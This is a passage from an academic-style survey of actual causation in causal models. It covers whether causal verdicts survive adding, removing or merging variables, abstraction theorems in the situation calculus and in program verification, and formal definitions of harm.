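Recording more detail doesn't help either. If digesting a meal slows down a poison, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the exact death that occurred. A distant planet and the gravity of Billy's rock both slightly alter the path of Suzy's rock, so they would count as causes too. Lewis replies that we can ignore negligible differences, and that Suzy's throw usually makes a much bigger difference than Billy's. This reply turns a yes-or-no verdict into a matter of degree, so a coarse model would have to preserve the sizes of the differences.

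Bennett adds a complication about delays. Heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and lightning starts a forest fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. Bennett finds it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire, although people readily count events that make a fire happen sooner as causes. Suppose also that without the June lightning the forest would have burned in August. The but-for test then gives different results for three ways of describing the outcome:

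| Outcome | Without the April rain | Without the June lightning | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forest burned in June | No, in May | No, in August | Rain and lightning |
| The forest burned at some time | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| The forest burned by the end of June | Yes | No | Lightning |

Only "burned by the end of June" gives the verdict Bennett wants. That description fits his proposal that causing a fire means making something burn at a certain time rather than later or never.

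Lewis prefers to treat delays and accelerations alike, and notes that Bennett later rejected the asymmetry. If they are right, the rain should count as a cause of the June fire as much as the lightning does. We can answer all three questions with a model that records the month of the fire, but anyone who reduces the month to a single yes-or-no variable has to choose one of them.

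## Can adding or removing a variable change who caused what?

Dropping the variables for whose rock hit the bottle changed the verdict on Suzy's throw. A still finer model that includes the rocks' paths through the air might change it again. If verdicts keep changing as we add variables, the fine model has no settled verdict for a coarse model to preserve.

### What makes a model appropriate

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgments about what caused an event depend partly on the modeler. Once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions, but no set of variables is uniquely correct. An engineer might name the road design as the cause of a serious traffic accident, while a sociologist might name the nearby pub where the driver got drunk and a psychologist the driver's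 recent breakup. A causal model with suitable variables can support any of these answers.

A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to defend the model behind that claim, and Halpern and Hitchcock suggest some grounds for criticising such models. Separate variables shouldn't represent logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha said hello and another whether she said it loudly, nobody can set the first to no and the second to yes. Variables also need enough values. Soldiers may obey a major over a sergeant when their orders conflict, but a model in which the only possible order is to march can't represent a conflict.

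They add that the values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive. The merged variable H from the previous section meets this condition, but using it still does not preserve the verdict on Suzy.

Another test of a model is whether its verdict stays the same as variables are added. If the verdict keeps changing as a lawyer's opponent adds variables one at a time, the opponent has good grounds to reject any model in the sequence, but if it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that new variables matter only if they change the pattern of causal paths, and they left a precise condition to later work.

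### How an antidote stops being a cause

Halpern took up the question in 2014. He considers only additions that leave the relations among the old variables alone. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if both have the same contexts and

value of X in M_small(u, W = w) = value of X in M_large(u, W = w)

for every context u, every old variable X and every setting w of the other old variables W. The two models then agree on every counterfactual about the old variables.

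In one of his examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote to the coffee, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then S = R or B.

Halpern uses the 2005 definition of an actual cause, which allows other variables to take values they didn't actually have. Some change of this kind must make survival depend on the antidote. The victim must also survive with the antidote if we undo part of that change or return other variables to their actual values. The test goes as follows:

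1. Suppose that the assassin had poisoned the coffee, so R = 0.
2. The victim then dies without the antidote and survives with it.
3. If we return R to 1 and keep the antidote, the victim still survives.

The antidote therefore counts as a cause of survival, although most people would say that it wasn't one. Now add a variable N for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. The equations become N = (not R) and B, and S = R or N. Substituting the first into the second gives S = R or B again, so this is a conservative extension. But the test now has a different result:

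1. Suppose again that R = 0.
2. Without the antidote, N is 0 and the victim dies. With it, N is 1 and the victim survives.
3. Return N to its actual value of 0, since there was no poison to neutralise. The victim now dies despite the antidote.

No other change helps, because the victim survives anyway as long as the coffee contains no poison, and fixing N stops the antidote from affecting survival. The antidote is therefore no longer a cause, and under Halpern's modified definition it is no longer part of one.

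The extra variable here describes a chemical reaction, but Halpern also adds variables that correspond to nothing physical. In a circuit suggested by Wolfgang Spohn, a bulb lights if source A has power and the switch is to the left, or if source B has power and the switch is to the right. Halpern adds a "structuring" variable for each of these two ways of lighting the bulb. As with the three-switch lamp in the previous section, a different pair of variables fits the same equation but changes the verdict about causation. He says that adding a variable commits the modeler to being able to intervene on it, for instance by breaking a connection. People who disagree about the variables can therefore investigate whether those interventions are possible.

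### Verdicts that never settle

Adding a variable can also turn an event into a cause. For example, an engineer flips a switch so that a train uses the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one, which is always clear. In a model with only the switch and the arrival as variables, the train arrives either way, so the flip isn't a cause of the arrival.

Now we add a variable for whether the left-hand track is clear. The train arrives if the switch is set to the right or the left-hand track is clear. Under the 2005 definition, the flip becomes a cause of the arrival, because we can suppose that the left-hand track is blocked.

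Next, we add a signal that shows whether the left-hand track is clear, and a brake that stops any train on the right-hand track if the signal is wrong. The signal is never wrong unless someone tampers with it, so this is again a conservative extension. To make the arrival depend on the flip, we still have to imagine an obstacle on the left. But if we then return the signal to its actual reading of "clear", the signal is wrong and the brake stops the train, so the flip is again not a cause. The modified definition gives the same sequence of answers if we ask whether the flip is part of a cause.

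Halpern proves that additions of this kind can continue forever, with the verdict switching between yes and no at every step. All these models agree on every counterfactual about the original variables. He finds this somewhat disconcerting but doesn't think it is a problem in practice, because each switch back to yes relies on a new variable taking an abnormal value, such as an obstacle on a track that is always clear.

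### What normality settles

A forest fire example gives an independent reason to consider normality. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a forest, lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to start a fire. The equation is fire = match or lightning, which has the same form as S = R or B. Yet it seems reasonable to call both the match and the lightning causes of the fire, but not to call the antidote a cause of survival. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can't yield both judgments in these simple models.

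Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank complete states of the model by how abnormal they are, and test for causes using only states at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, one of them is assigned to a patient called Billy, and nobody treats him. The actual state has rank 2. A state in which the assigned doctor treats Billy is more normal and has rank 1, while one in which another doctor treats him is less normal and has rank 3. Only the assigned doctor's failure to treat Billy then counts as a cause of his continued illness, although treatment by any of the other doctors would also have cured him.

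The ranks can reflect what usually happens, moral norms, rules, or how machines and organs are supposed to work. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a department allowed administrative assistants but not professors to take pens. People were more likely to call it a cause when a professor took a pen than when an assistant did. The modeler also has a lot of freedom in choosing the ranks. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a suitable choice could make any claim about an actual cause false.

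Halpern proves that normality can stop the endless alternation. He assumes that, in the smaller and larger models alike, the same changes to the old variables are at least as normal as what actually happened, and that no state in which a new variable departs from its equation is that normal. Under these assumptions, a single event that isn't a cause in the smaller model can't become one in the larger model. Adding variables can still stop an event from being a cause, but adding more can't make it a cause again.

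Combinations of events are a partial exception. In an example with two scanners that record a vote, the first scanner's reading is a cause of the candidate's win. A cause must be minimal, so the two readings together are not a cause. Adding a variable makes each reading alone a non-cause, and the pair becomes a cause. Adding another variable makes the pair a non-cause again. Even for combinations, adding variables can't change a verdict from yes to no and back to yes.

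These proofs use the 2005 definition. Under the modified definition, the same assumptions give a stronger result. If the state that results from changing the candidate cause must obey the equations of all the new variables, then holding a new variable at its actual value changes nothing, because the variable would have had that value anyway. A combination of old events is therefore a cause in the larger model exactly when it is a cause in the smaller one.

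But under the modified definition, these assumptions guarantee stable verdicts only by making the new variables useless. In the rock-throwing model, the hits were added to single out Suzy's throw as the cause. The test that does this violates the equation for Billy's hit, so the assumptions rule it out, and the two throws are again equal parts of one cause.

### Removing only inessential variables

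In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) instead looks for a definition whose verdicts stay the same when we remove an inessential variable. He gives a precise test for which variables are inessential.

Suppose a match lights if someone strikes it and there is oxygen. If there is oxygen, we can leave out the variable for oxygen and say that the match lights if someone strikes it. If there isn't, leaving out the variable gives an equation in which the match never lights, which wrongly makes striking irrelevant. Gallow therefore counts a variable that nothing else in the model affects as inessential if, once we replace it with its actual value, every equation can still produce all the values of the variable it determines.

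To be inessential, an intermediate variable must also have exactly one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and its cause must not also affect that effect directly. A variable for whether current is flowing between a light switch and a bulb meets these conditions. The variable for neutralised poison is essential because it depends on both the assassin and the bodyguard. The variables for the hits in the rock-throwing example are also essential.

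Gallow's requirement seems modest, but Halpern's modified definition doesn't meet it. In one of Gallow's examples, a tax cut needs one more vote. Tammy would rather vote against it but will vote in favour if necessary. Sammy votes in favour, so Tammy votes against. Suppose also that a clerk counts Sammy's vote. The equations are

- clerk counts Sammy's vote = Sammy votes yes
- Tammy votes yes = Tammy is willing and Sammy doesn't vote yes
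- tax cut passes = clerk counts Sammy's vote or Tammy votes yes

Sammy's vote is a cause under the modified definition, because the tax cut fails if we hold Tammy's vote at no and change his. Tammy's willingness is inessential, and once we remove it, so is her vote. Removing both leaves

tax cut passes = clerk counts Sammy's vote or Sammy doesn't vote yes.

If we now change Sammy's vote to no, the tax cut passes whether or not we hold the clerk's count fixed, so his vote is no longer a cause or even part of one.

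Gallow's own theory avoids this by following chains of dependence. It labels each value as default or deviant, where a deviant value departs from what would happen without interference. Roughly, an event causes an outcome if both are deviant and a chain of variables connects them, each depending on the one before. The theory adds a further condition for paths that split and rejoin. Sammy's vote leads to the clerk's count and then to the tax cut, and this chain remains when Tammy is removed from the model.

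The theory has several costs. One is that it needs default and deviant labels, and Gallow acknowledges that a complete theory would have to explain how to assign them. Another is that it gives up some intuitive causes of things that didn't happen. Suppose that a guard stops a thief whom a second guard would otherwise have stopped. The second guard stands back if the first steps in. After we remove the inessential variables, the equations are

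- first guard blocks the thief = first guard steps in
- theft = first guard steps in and doesn't block the thief

Suppose a boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and lives. The hiker jumps if the boulder falls, and dies if it falls and he doesn't jump, so the equations have the same form as in the guard's case. Any theory that ignores inessential variables must therefore treat the guard and the boulder alike. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, so Gallow concludes that in cases like the guard's, the first preventer alone didn't cause the outcome, though the two guards together might have. He also allows that the verdict could change if theft counts as the default once a thief is on the way.

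Gallow's treatment of the rock-throwing structure also creates a problem for abstraction. He considers a coarse model without the essential intermediate variable incorrect, even if it gives the right answer for every counterfactual it can express, because it wrongly implies that the two candidate causes work along separate paths. His rules cover only the removal of variables, so they don't apply when a coarse model merges several variables into one.

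### What equivalent models must share

Beckers starts from the models rather than from a definition of causes. Part of his requirement from the previous section is that equivalent models agree on which events guarantee which others, step by step. They must also agree on which changes in some variables can lead, through a series of steps, to changes in others, both in general and in each context. Neither condition implies the other.

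He ignores the number of steps and paths, since a modeler can always insert another variable along a path. For example, E = 2 × C is equivalent to a model in which A and B both copy C and E = A + B. Changing C from 0 to 1 raises E from 0 to 2 in both. The two models of the antidote aren't equivalent. In the smaller one the antidote guarantees survival, but in the larger one it leads to the next step, neutralisation, only if there is poison.

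Beckers suggests judging definitions of actual causes by whether they give the same verdicts in equivalent models. He notes that Gallow's removals satisfy his definition of equivalence, so the models with and without Tammy are equivalent. The modified definition's verdict about Sammy differs between them, which counts against that definition. In the antidote case, by contrast, the verdict changes because the smaller model leaves out essential information. This approach helps show whether a definition or a coarse model is at fault, but Beckers left extending it from shared variables to abstraction maps for future work.

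### Is one choice of variables best?

Halpern and Hitchcock answer that causal claims are always relative to a model. Two more recent definitions, by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, also define a cause relative to a model and the facts in it. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) proves that these two definitions are equivalent.

The philosopher Ned Hall objected to this sort of relativity with an example in which A determines B, D determines E, and all four are 1. D is plainly not a cause of B. But if we replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree and 0 otherwise, then B is 1 exactly when X equals D. D therefore becomes a but-for cause of B, a result Hall called silly.

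Halpern replies that it makes sense in some situations. Suppose that pollsters want to know which party Betty and Edward prefer. If one pollster asks Betty and another asks Edward, the report on Edward doesn't affect Betty's record. But if the first pollster learns only that the two agree, the report on Edward helps determine Betty's record. However, we could find out which model is right by changing the report on Edward and checking whether Betty's record changes. The models in the antidote and train examples agree on all such experiments with their shared variables, so those examples are better evidence that the choice of variables matters.

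Someone could instead let the most detailed appropriate model decide. Without assumptions about normality, Halpern's endless sequence shows that there may be no final verdict. With those assumptions, adding variables can change the verdict on a single event at most once, from "cause" to "not a cause", so only a negative verdict is final. Gallow's later theory, in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, guarantees the opposite, that adding variables never overturns a verdict that something was a cause.

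This approach also needs an account of which models are appropriate. McDonald proposes a new principle for choosing them in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, partly because cases with the same equations can seem to call for different causal verdicts. She notes that people who think causation is objective have reason to resist using norms to explain the difference.

A third view is that more detail can make a causal claim worse. Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than necessary. For the bird that pecks at anything red, the proportional cause is the target's being red, not its being crimson. James Woodward developed a similar idea in terms of interventions, on which a description of the cause should convey when each possible state of the effect would occur and omit distinctions that make no difference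 to it. Laura Franklin-Hall objected that this doesn't clearly favour the coarser variable. A variable whose only values are crimson and blue also seems to meet this standard, since the bird pecks at crimson but not at blue.

If proportionality is right, a coarse model could sometimes identify the right cause where a fine model doesn't. But the right level of detail depends on the effect. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A variable for whether he pushes hard is proportional to the door's opening and enough to explain it. But if he has also left on a sensitive alarm that any push sets off, that variable is too coarse, and the model needs a separate value for a normal push. Proportionality also concerns how finely to describe a cause, so it doesn't determine which intermediate events a model should include, such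 as a rock hitting a bottle.

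## When can it be proved that causes carry over?

When an infusion pump gives a patient an overdose, the pump may have run slightly faster than programmed, or its safety interlock may have reacted too late. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, use this example to explain why engineers would like to look for causes in a small, coarse model and then trace them down to a detailed one. They suggest two properties that would make this safe. An abstraction is correct if every cause in the coarse model corresponds to a cause in the detailed model, and complete if every cause in the detailed model corresponds to a cause in the coarse one. At the time, they knew of no work on how causes behave under abstraction in structural equation models.

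Judgments about causes depend on the choice of variables. But given two models and a definition of a cause, whether the abstraction is correct or complete is a mathematical question, and much of the answer follows from the definitions.

### What a match over whole clusters guarantees

The setting here is a constructive abstraction, with causes defined by Halpern's modified definition. In brief, this definition requires that both events happened, that the outcome depends on the candidate cause with some witness held fixed, and that the candidate is minimal.

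Suppose that X = x meets the first two conditions in the coarse context τ_U(u), with the alternative value x′ and a witness W whose actual value is w. X and W can each consist of several variables. Let C_X and C_W be the clusters that X and W summarise, and let c and d be the values these clusters actually have in the fine context u. Because the models match when nobody intervenes, c summarises to x and d to w. Now choose any values c′ that summarise to x′. The match in context u gives

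τ(M_fine(u, C_X = c′, C_W = d)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), X = x′, W = w).

The outcome fails on the right-hand side, so its fine counterpart fails on the left-hand side. C_X = c therefore meets the first two conditions in the fine model. It may not be minimal, but the smallest group of its variables that still meets both conditions is a cause. So whenever there is a cause in the coarse model, the corresponding clusters contain a cause in the fine model.

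This is not full correctness, because the cause in the fine model may be smaller than the clusters that contain it. When the coarse model merges the two rocks' hits, Suzy's and Billy's throws together form one cause of the shattering. In the fine model, the two throws together also meet the first two conditions, but Suzy's throw meets them on its own, so minimality removes Billy's. Someone who has only the coarse model can conclude that the two throws contain a cause, but would be wrong to conclude that Billy's throw was part of one.

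The reverse direction needs an extra condition. Suppose a fine cause and at least one of its witnesses both consist of whole clusters. The equation above then applies from left to right. The outcome fails in the fine model after the intervention, so it also fails in the coarse model after the corresponding intervention, and the coarse event meets the first two conditions. The coarse event is also minimal, because if a smaller part of it met both conditions, the clusters corresponding to that part would meet them in the fine model, and the fine cause would not be minimal.

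The fine cause doesn't have to include every variable in its clusters. If it is only part of a cluster, we can change that part, see what values the rest of the cluster takes, and then set the whole cluster to those values. This produces the same state of the model as changing the part alone, so the coarse event still meets the first two conditions. But minimality can fail. In the election with 52 votes in favour, three of those votes, one from each bloc, are a cause of the win. The three bloc totals together are not a cause in the coarse model, because changing any one of them would be enough to lose.

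In the rock-throwing example, the condition on the witness is the one that fails when both hits are in one cluster, because the witness for Suzy's throw contains only Billy's hit.

Suppose we instead merge each person's throw with the same person's hit. The coarse model has a variable S for Suzy, with the actual value (1, 1) because she threw and hit, and a variable B for Billy, with the actual value (1, 0) because he threw but didn't hit the intact bottle. If we set S to (0, 0) and hold B at (1, 0), neither rock hits and the bottle survives. S = (1, 1) is therefore a cause by itself, and B = (1, 0) is not part of any cause, as in the fine model. Whether the verdict carries over depends on which variables are merged. This coarse model has three variables and the one with merged hits has four, so a coarser model can do better than a finer one.

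Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, a witness can include variables that the coarse model drops without preventing a cause from carrying over, because those variables don't influence the ones the model keeps. Looser definitions allow a coarse model that drops the variables for the hits, and the witness for Suzy's throw then has no counterpart in that model.

### Would matching every mechanism help?

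Lorenz and Tull define a stricter form of constructive abstraction, called mechanism-level abstraction, that may be a natural candidate for preserving causes. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares how the whole models behave after an intervention, and mechanism-level abstraction also compares their parts. Each coarse equation must correspond to a piece of the fine model that computes a variable's cluster from the clusters of its direct causes. Running that piece and then summarising its output must give the same result as summarising its inputs and then applying the coarse equation.

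Lorenz and Tull prove that this depends on a condition on the fine model's arrows. For deterministic models, a constructive abstraction qualifies exactly when no variable in one cluster can influence another cluster by a path that avoids the clusters that directly cause the second one in the coarse model. For models whose mechanisms involve chance, there is a further condition that no dropped variable may influence two clusters by such paths. They leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions qualify.

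The merged hits pass this test. In the fine model, the only paths into the two hits start from the two throws, which are the direct causes of H in the coarse model, and the throws affect the bottle only through the hits. The part of the fine model that corresponds to H consists of the two equations for the hits. Every mechanism matches, but Suzy's throw by itself is no longer a cause in the coarse model, because testing for causes requires separating the two hits and matching mechanisms treats them as a unit.

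The stricter definition does exclude another way of losing a cause. Suppose a proposition needs 50 of 99 votes, and 49 of the first 97 voters have voted for it. A rumour makes one of the last two voters vote yes and the other vote no. Without the rumour, each would have done the opposite, and the proposition would still have passed. In the fine model, the rumour is a cause of the proposition passing under the modified definition, because if we undo the rumour and hold the "no" vote fixed, both vote no and the proposition fails. If the coarse model replaces the two votes with the number of yes votes between them, that number is 1 with or without the rumour, so the rumour is no longer a cause. This is a constructive abstraction. But because the fine model has a path from the rumour to the two votes, it is a mechanism-level abstraction only if the coarse model keeps an arrow from the rumour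 to the total, even though the rumour doesn't change the total.

| Coarse model | Mechanism-level abstraction? | Keeps the fine verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The rocks' hits dropped | Yes | No |
| The rocks' hits merged | Yes | No |
| Each person's throw and hit merged | Yes | Yes |
| The last two votes merged | No | No |

It is also debatable whether the verdict in the rumour example is worth keeping, since the example has the same form as the one in which someone flips a switch and the train arrives anyway.

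### Causes in a sequence of actions

Another approach is to use a fairly ordinary notion of abstraction but change the definition of a cause. *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A theory in this logic specifies when each action is possible and which facts it makes true or false. A story is a sequence of actions.

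An action in the story is an achievement cause of an effect if the effect was false just before the action, became true with it and stayed true until the end. Batusov and Soutchanski then work backwards to build a chain of causes. Certain conditions had to hold for that action to be possible and to have the effect it did. The action that last made those conditions true is also a cause, and so on back to the start of the story.

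The order of events replaces the witnesses used in Halpern's definition. If Suzy throws, Billy throws and Suzy's rock hits, in that order, the bottle shatters when her rock hits, and the hit was possible because she had thrown. Billy's throw is not part of this chain, and showing this doesn't require imagining a situation in which his rock is kept from hitting.

The two definitions can give different results. In the forest fire example with the match and the lightning, Halpern's modified definition counts the two together as one cause. Under Batusov and Soutchanski's definition, only the one that came first is a cause. They admit that overlooking the lightning when the match came first may seem like a limitation, but point out that one can recover all the relevant events by considering every order that fits the story.

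### From actions to programs

Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski (2022), in *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, prove that achievement causes carry over between a coarse theory and a fine one. Their example is a rescue robot that starts at a station. Suppose that in the fine theory it updates its software, goes to the site of an emergency and removes rubble there. Removing the rubble is the primary cause of the rubble being cleared, because it makes that fact true. Going to the site is an indirect cause, because the robot can remove rubble only at its own location. Updating the software is not a cause.

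The coarse theory has the action "rescue" in place of the last two. A refinement mapping translates each coarse action into a program of fine actions and each coarse fact into a condition in the fine theory. "Rescue" becomes the program "evacuate people or remove rubble", which leaves the choice open. "The robot has aided in the rescue" becomes "the robot has evacuated people or removed rubble".

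Because a program can run in several ways, Banihashemi and colleagues distinguish weak from strong potential causes. A program is a weak potential cause of an effect if at least one run brings it about, and a strong potential cause if every run does. If Suzy buys a lottery ticket that wins, buying a ticket was a weak potential cause of her winning, since she could have bought a different one. The rescue program is only a weak potential cause of the rubble being cleared, because the robot could have evacuated people instead, but it is a strong potential cause of the robot aiding in the rescue.

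To compare the theories they use bisimulation, a standard tool in computer science for showing that two systems behave alike. It pairs coarse situations with fine ones so that:

- paired situations agree on all coarse facts
- if a coarse action is possible in one, some run of its program is possible in the other, and the resulting situations are again paired
- if a run of the program is possible, so is the coarse action, again with paired results

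A theory may leave facts open, such as whether a site has rubble, so several possible worlds can fit it. The coarse theory is a sound abstraction if every world that fits the fine theory has a bisimilar world that fits the coarse one. It is complete if every world that fits the coarse theory has a bisimilar one that fits the fine theory. ("Complete" here describes the theories, whereas Gössler and colleagues apply the word to causes.)

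### Two assumptions and a gate that flickers

Getting from coarse causes to fine ones requires two further assumptions. The first is that everything that can happen in the fine theory is part of carrying out some sequence of coarse actions, so the robot can't do anything that the coarse theory doesn't describe.

This excludes some coarse descriptions of the rocks. Suppose the coarse actions are "Suzy throws and hits" and "Billy throws and hits or misses", each carried out by a two-step program. In the actual story, Billy throws while Suzy's rock is still in the air. Running the two programs one after the other, in either order, cannot produce this sequence of events.

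The second assumption rules out effects that switch back and forth during an action. Suppose a robot opens a gate and then tests it by closing and reopening it. In the coarse theory, the gate stays open throughout the test, so the robot's first action is the primary cause of the gate's being open at the end. In the fine theory, the gate is briefly closed during the test, so the last action to open it is the second step of the test.

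Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that in such a case the later program is the only primary cause in the fine theory. But their definition also requires the effect to be false when the program starts, and the gate was already open when the test began. Read literally, the definition counts neither program as a cause. On both readings the first action is no longer a primary cause, which is why they need the assumption.

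The assumption as worded doesn't rule out every flicker, though. It requires that if an individual fact that helps make up a coarse fact is true before and after an action, it stays true throughout. Suppose the coarse fact is "a gate is open" and there are two gates. The robot opens the north gate. Later it switches routes by closing the north gate and then opening the south one. Neither gate is open both before and after the switch, so the assumption doesn't apply to either, yet for a moment both are closed. Opening the north gate is then the primary cause in the coarse theory but not in the fine one, which contradicts the theorem as stated. Applying the assumption to the whole effect, here "a gate is open", would repair the theorem.

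### What the theorems cover

With that repair, the four main results are as follows. In each, the effect is false at the start and true at the end.

- **Theorem 15, coarse to fine.** If the abstraction is sound and both assumptions hold, the program for a coarse primary cause is the only primary cause in the fine theory.
- **Theorem 16, coarse to fine.** Under the same conditions, indirect causes carry over too, if the fine theory leaves nothing about the initial situation open.
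- **Theorem 18, fine to coarse.** If the abstraction is complete and a coarse action's program is the primary cause in the fine theory, the action is the only primary cause in the coarse theory.
- **Theorem 19, fine to coarse.** The same holds for indirect causes, again if the fine theory leaves nothing about the initial situation open.

Each result about indirect causes covers one link in a causal chain. It assumes that a later action is a cause at both levels, and shows that the levels agree on what enabled that action. For the robot, Theorem 15 covers the link from "rescue" back to its program, and Theorem 16 covers the link from the program back to the trip to the site.

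Complete information matters here because what enabled an action depends on how the robot carried it out. The conditions that let it remove rubble may not be the ones that let it evacuate people. When a theory leaves the initial situation open, what enabled the action can differ from one possible world to another, so there may be no single condition to trace back.

Soundness also ensures that all runs of a sequence of coarse actions have the same coarse effects, so the weak causes that Theorems 15 and 16 carry over are also strong. For example, "the robot has aided in the rescue" is true whether the robot evacuated people or removed rubble. Someone who cares about only one of these needs a coarse theory that distinguishes them.

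These theorems go further than the result for whole clusters because they guarantee, under their conditions, that primary causes carry over exactly and in both directions. This is possible largely because, under their definition, finding a primary achievement cause only requires knowing when the effect was true, and a good summary preserves that at the start and end of every coarse action. Halpern's definition also requires knowing what would have happened if someone had changed one thing and held another fixed, and the summary may have merged the two.

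The theorems therefore may not hold for Halpern's causes. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) describes a partial link that Batusov and Soutchanski proved. When a structural model is translated into the situation calculus, each part of a cause in Halpern's sense has a counterpart in an achievement chain. But the paper also shows that the definitions can identify different causes. In its example, a robot picks up block C and then block D, and the effect is that it holds C or D. The achievement cause is picking up C. Under Liu and Belle's own definition, which depends on what would have happened without the first part of the story, the cause is both actions together. The modified definition gives the same result in a simple structural model of the story. Liu and Belle prove that their cause always includes every action in the achievement chain, but it can also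 include others.

Banihashemi and colleagues leave approximate abstractions and actions with uncertain results to future work. Their theorems also assume that somebody has already found a coarse theory and shown it to be sound or complete. For a theory of human values, doing this would be most of the difficulty, since nobody has written down the program of fine actions that corresponds to "break a promise".

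### Finding causes by refining a coarse model

In program verification, a coarse model has a different use, as a starting point in the search for causes. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, apply this to safety failures in embedded systems, such as vehicle controllers. They search an abstract version of the system for a cause, in a sense based on Halpern and Pearl's. Any cause they find there corresponds to a cause in the full system. If they find none, they make the abstract version more detailed and search again.

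The abstract version combines an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the full system. The under-approximation contains only behaviour that the full system can produce, so if it contains a run without the failure, the full system has such a run too. The over-approximation contains all of the full system's behaviour and perhaps more, so whatever holds for all its runs also holds for all runs of the full system.

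Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that the method is sound but not complete. Any cause the search finds is real, but there may still be a cause at that level of detail when the search finds none. They also leave out minimality. This is the same pattern as with whole clusters. It suggests that one can treat a coarse verdict such as "the two throws together caused the shattering" as a reason to look more closely at the throws, and split the cluster of hits to find out whose rock it was.

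*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) extends the method to systems that involve chance, which the situation-calculus theorems don't cover. It adapts a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn. Roughly, an event is a cause if, with certain facts held fixed, the effect is more likely after the event than in any alternative without it.

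One of their examples is a car that has to get out of a valley and reach a flag. From its starting state it moves with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, it is at position 0.3, moving slowly and accelerating forwards. In the second, it is at position 0.4, moving faster and not accelerating. The car passes through the first state and then fails to reach the flag with probability 0.345, and it fails without passing through that state with probability 0.15. Since the first probability is larger, they count being in the first state as the cause of failure.

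This comparison depends on both how dangerous each state is and how often the car reaches it. Here the two states are equally likely, so the risk of failure is 69 percent from the first and 30 percent from the second, and the verdict seems reasonable. But suppose the car reached the first state 90 percent of the time and both states led to failure 10 percent of the time. The same calculation would give 0.09 for the first state and 0.01 for the second, so the first would count as a cause even though being in it did not change the risk of failure.

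Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested their method on the car, a simulated lunar lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot. Abstraction made the search up to 95 percent more efficient. As in the earlier work, a cause in the abstract system is also a cause in the full one. However, a sound abstraction also carries over any mistakes in the definition of a cause, such as counting a harmless but common state as one.

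## Does harm survive abstraction, and should decisions depend on it?

Two treatments can have the same recovery rate even though only one of them kills patients. *Counterfactual harm* describes a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 percent, but according to Richens, Beard and Thompson, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

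Two formal definitions of harm can explain this preference. The first compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The second depends on whether the action caused an outcome worse than some default level of well-being. A coarse model can preserve harm under one definition but not the other.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues start by choosing a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. Suppose someone takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. The harm is then

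h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

Here y* is an outcome the default action could have produced for the same person, and U is that person's utility. The maximum means that only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Swapping the two utilities gives the definition of benefit.

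In the model of the two treatments, three independent facts about a patient determine the outcome. Half of patients would recover without treatment, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, while treatment 2 harms the 10 percent of patients who are allergic to it but would have recovered without treatment.

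Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 30 percentage points and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 40 points and an expected harm of 10. Anyone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. To favour treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm.

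### Harm as causing a worse outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default utility d instead of a default action. An event X = x harms a person in a given context if

1. the actual outcome o has a utility below d, and
2. there are an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" here follows Halpern's modified definition, which allows holding a witness at its actual value while changing X. Strict harm also requires that the actual outcome be no better than the one x′ would have led to with no witness held fixed.

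The paper illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. If we undo the swerve but hold fixed that the two cars don't collide, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. But without the swerve, the cars would have collided and injured him more badly, so the harm isn't strict compared with not swerving. Bob might object that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the stationary car. If the model includes that option and he is right, the harm is strict.

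Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

using whichever alternative makes this largest. Taking the smaller of d and u(o′) means that nobody is blamed for missing an unattainable default. If a diner has only 5 dollars in cash and tips all of it, for example, the waiter suffers no harm even if the usual tip is 20.

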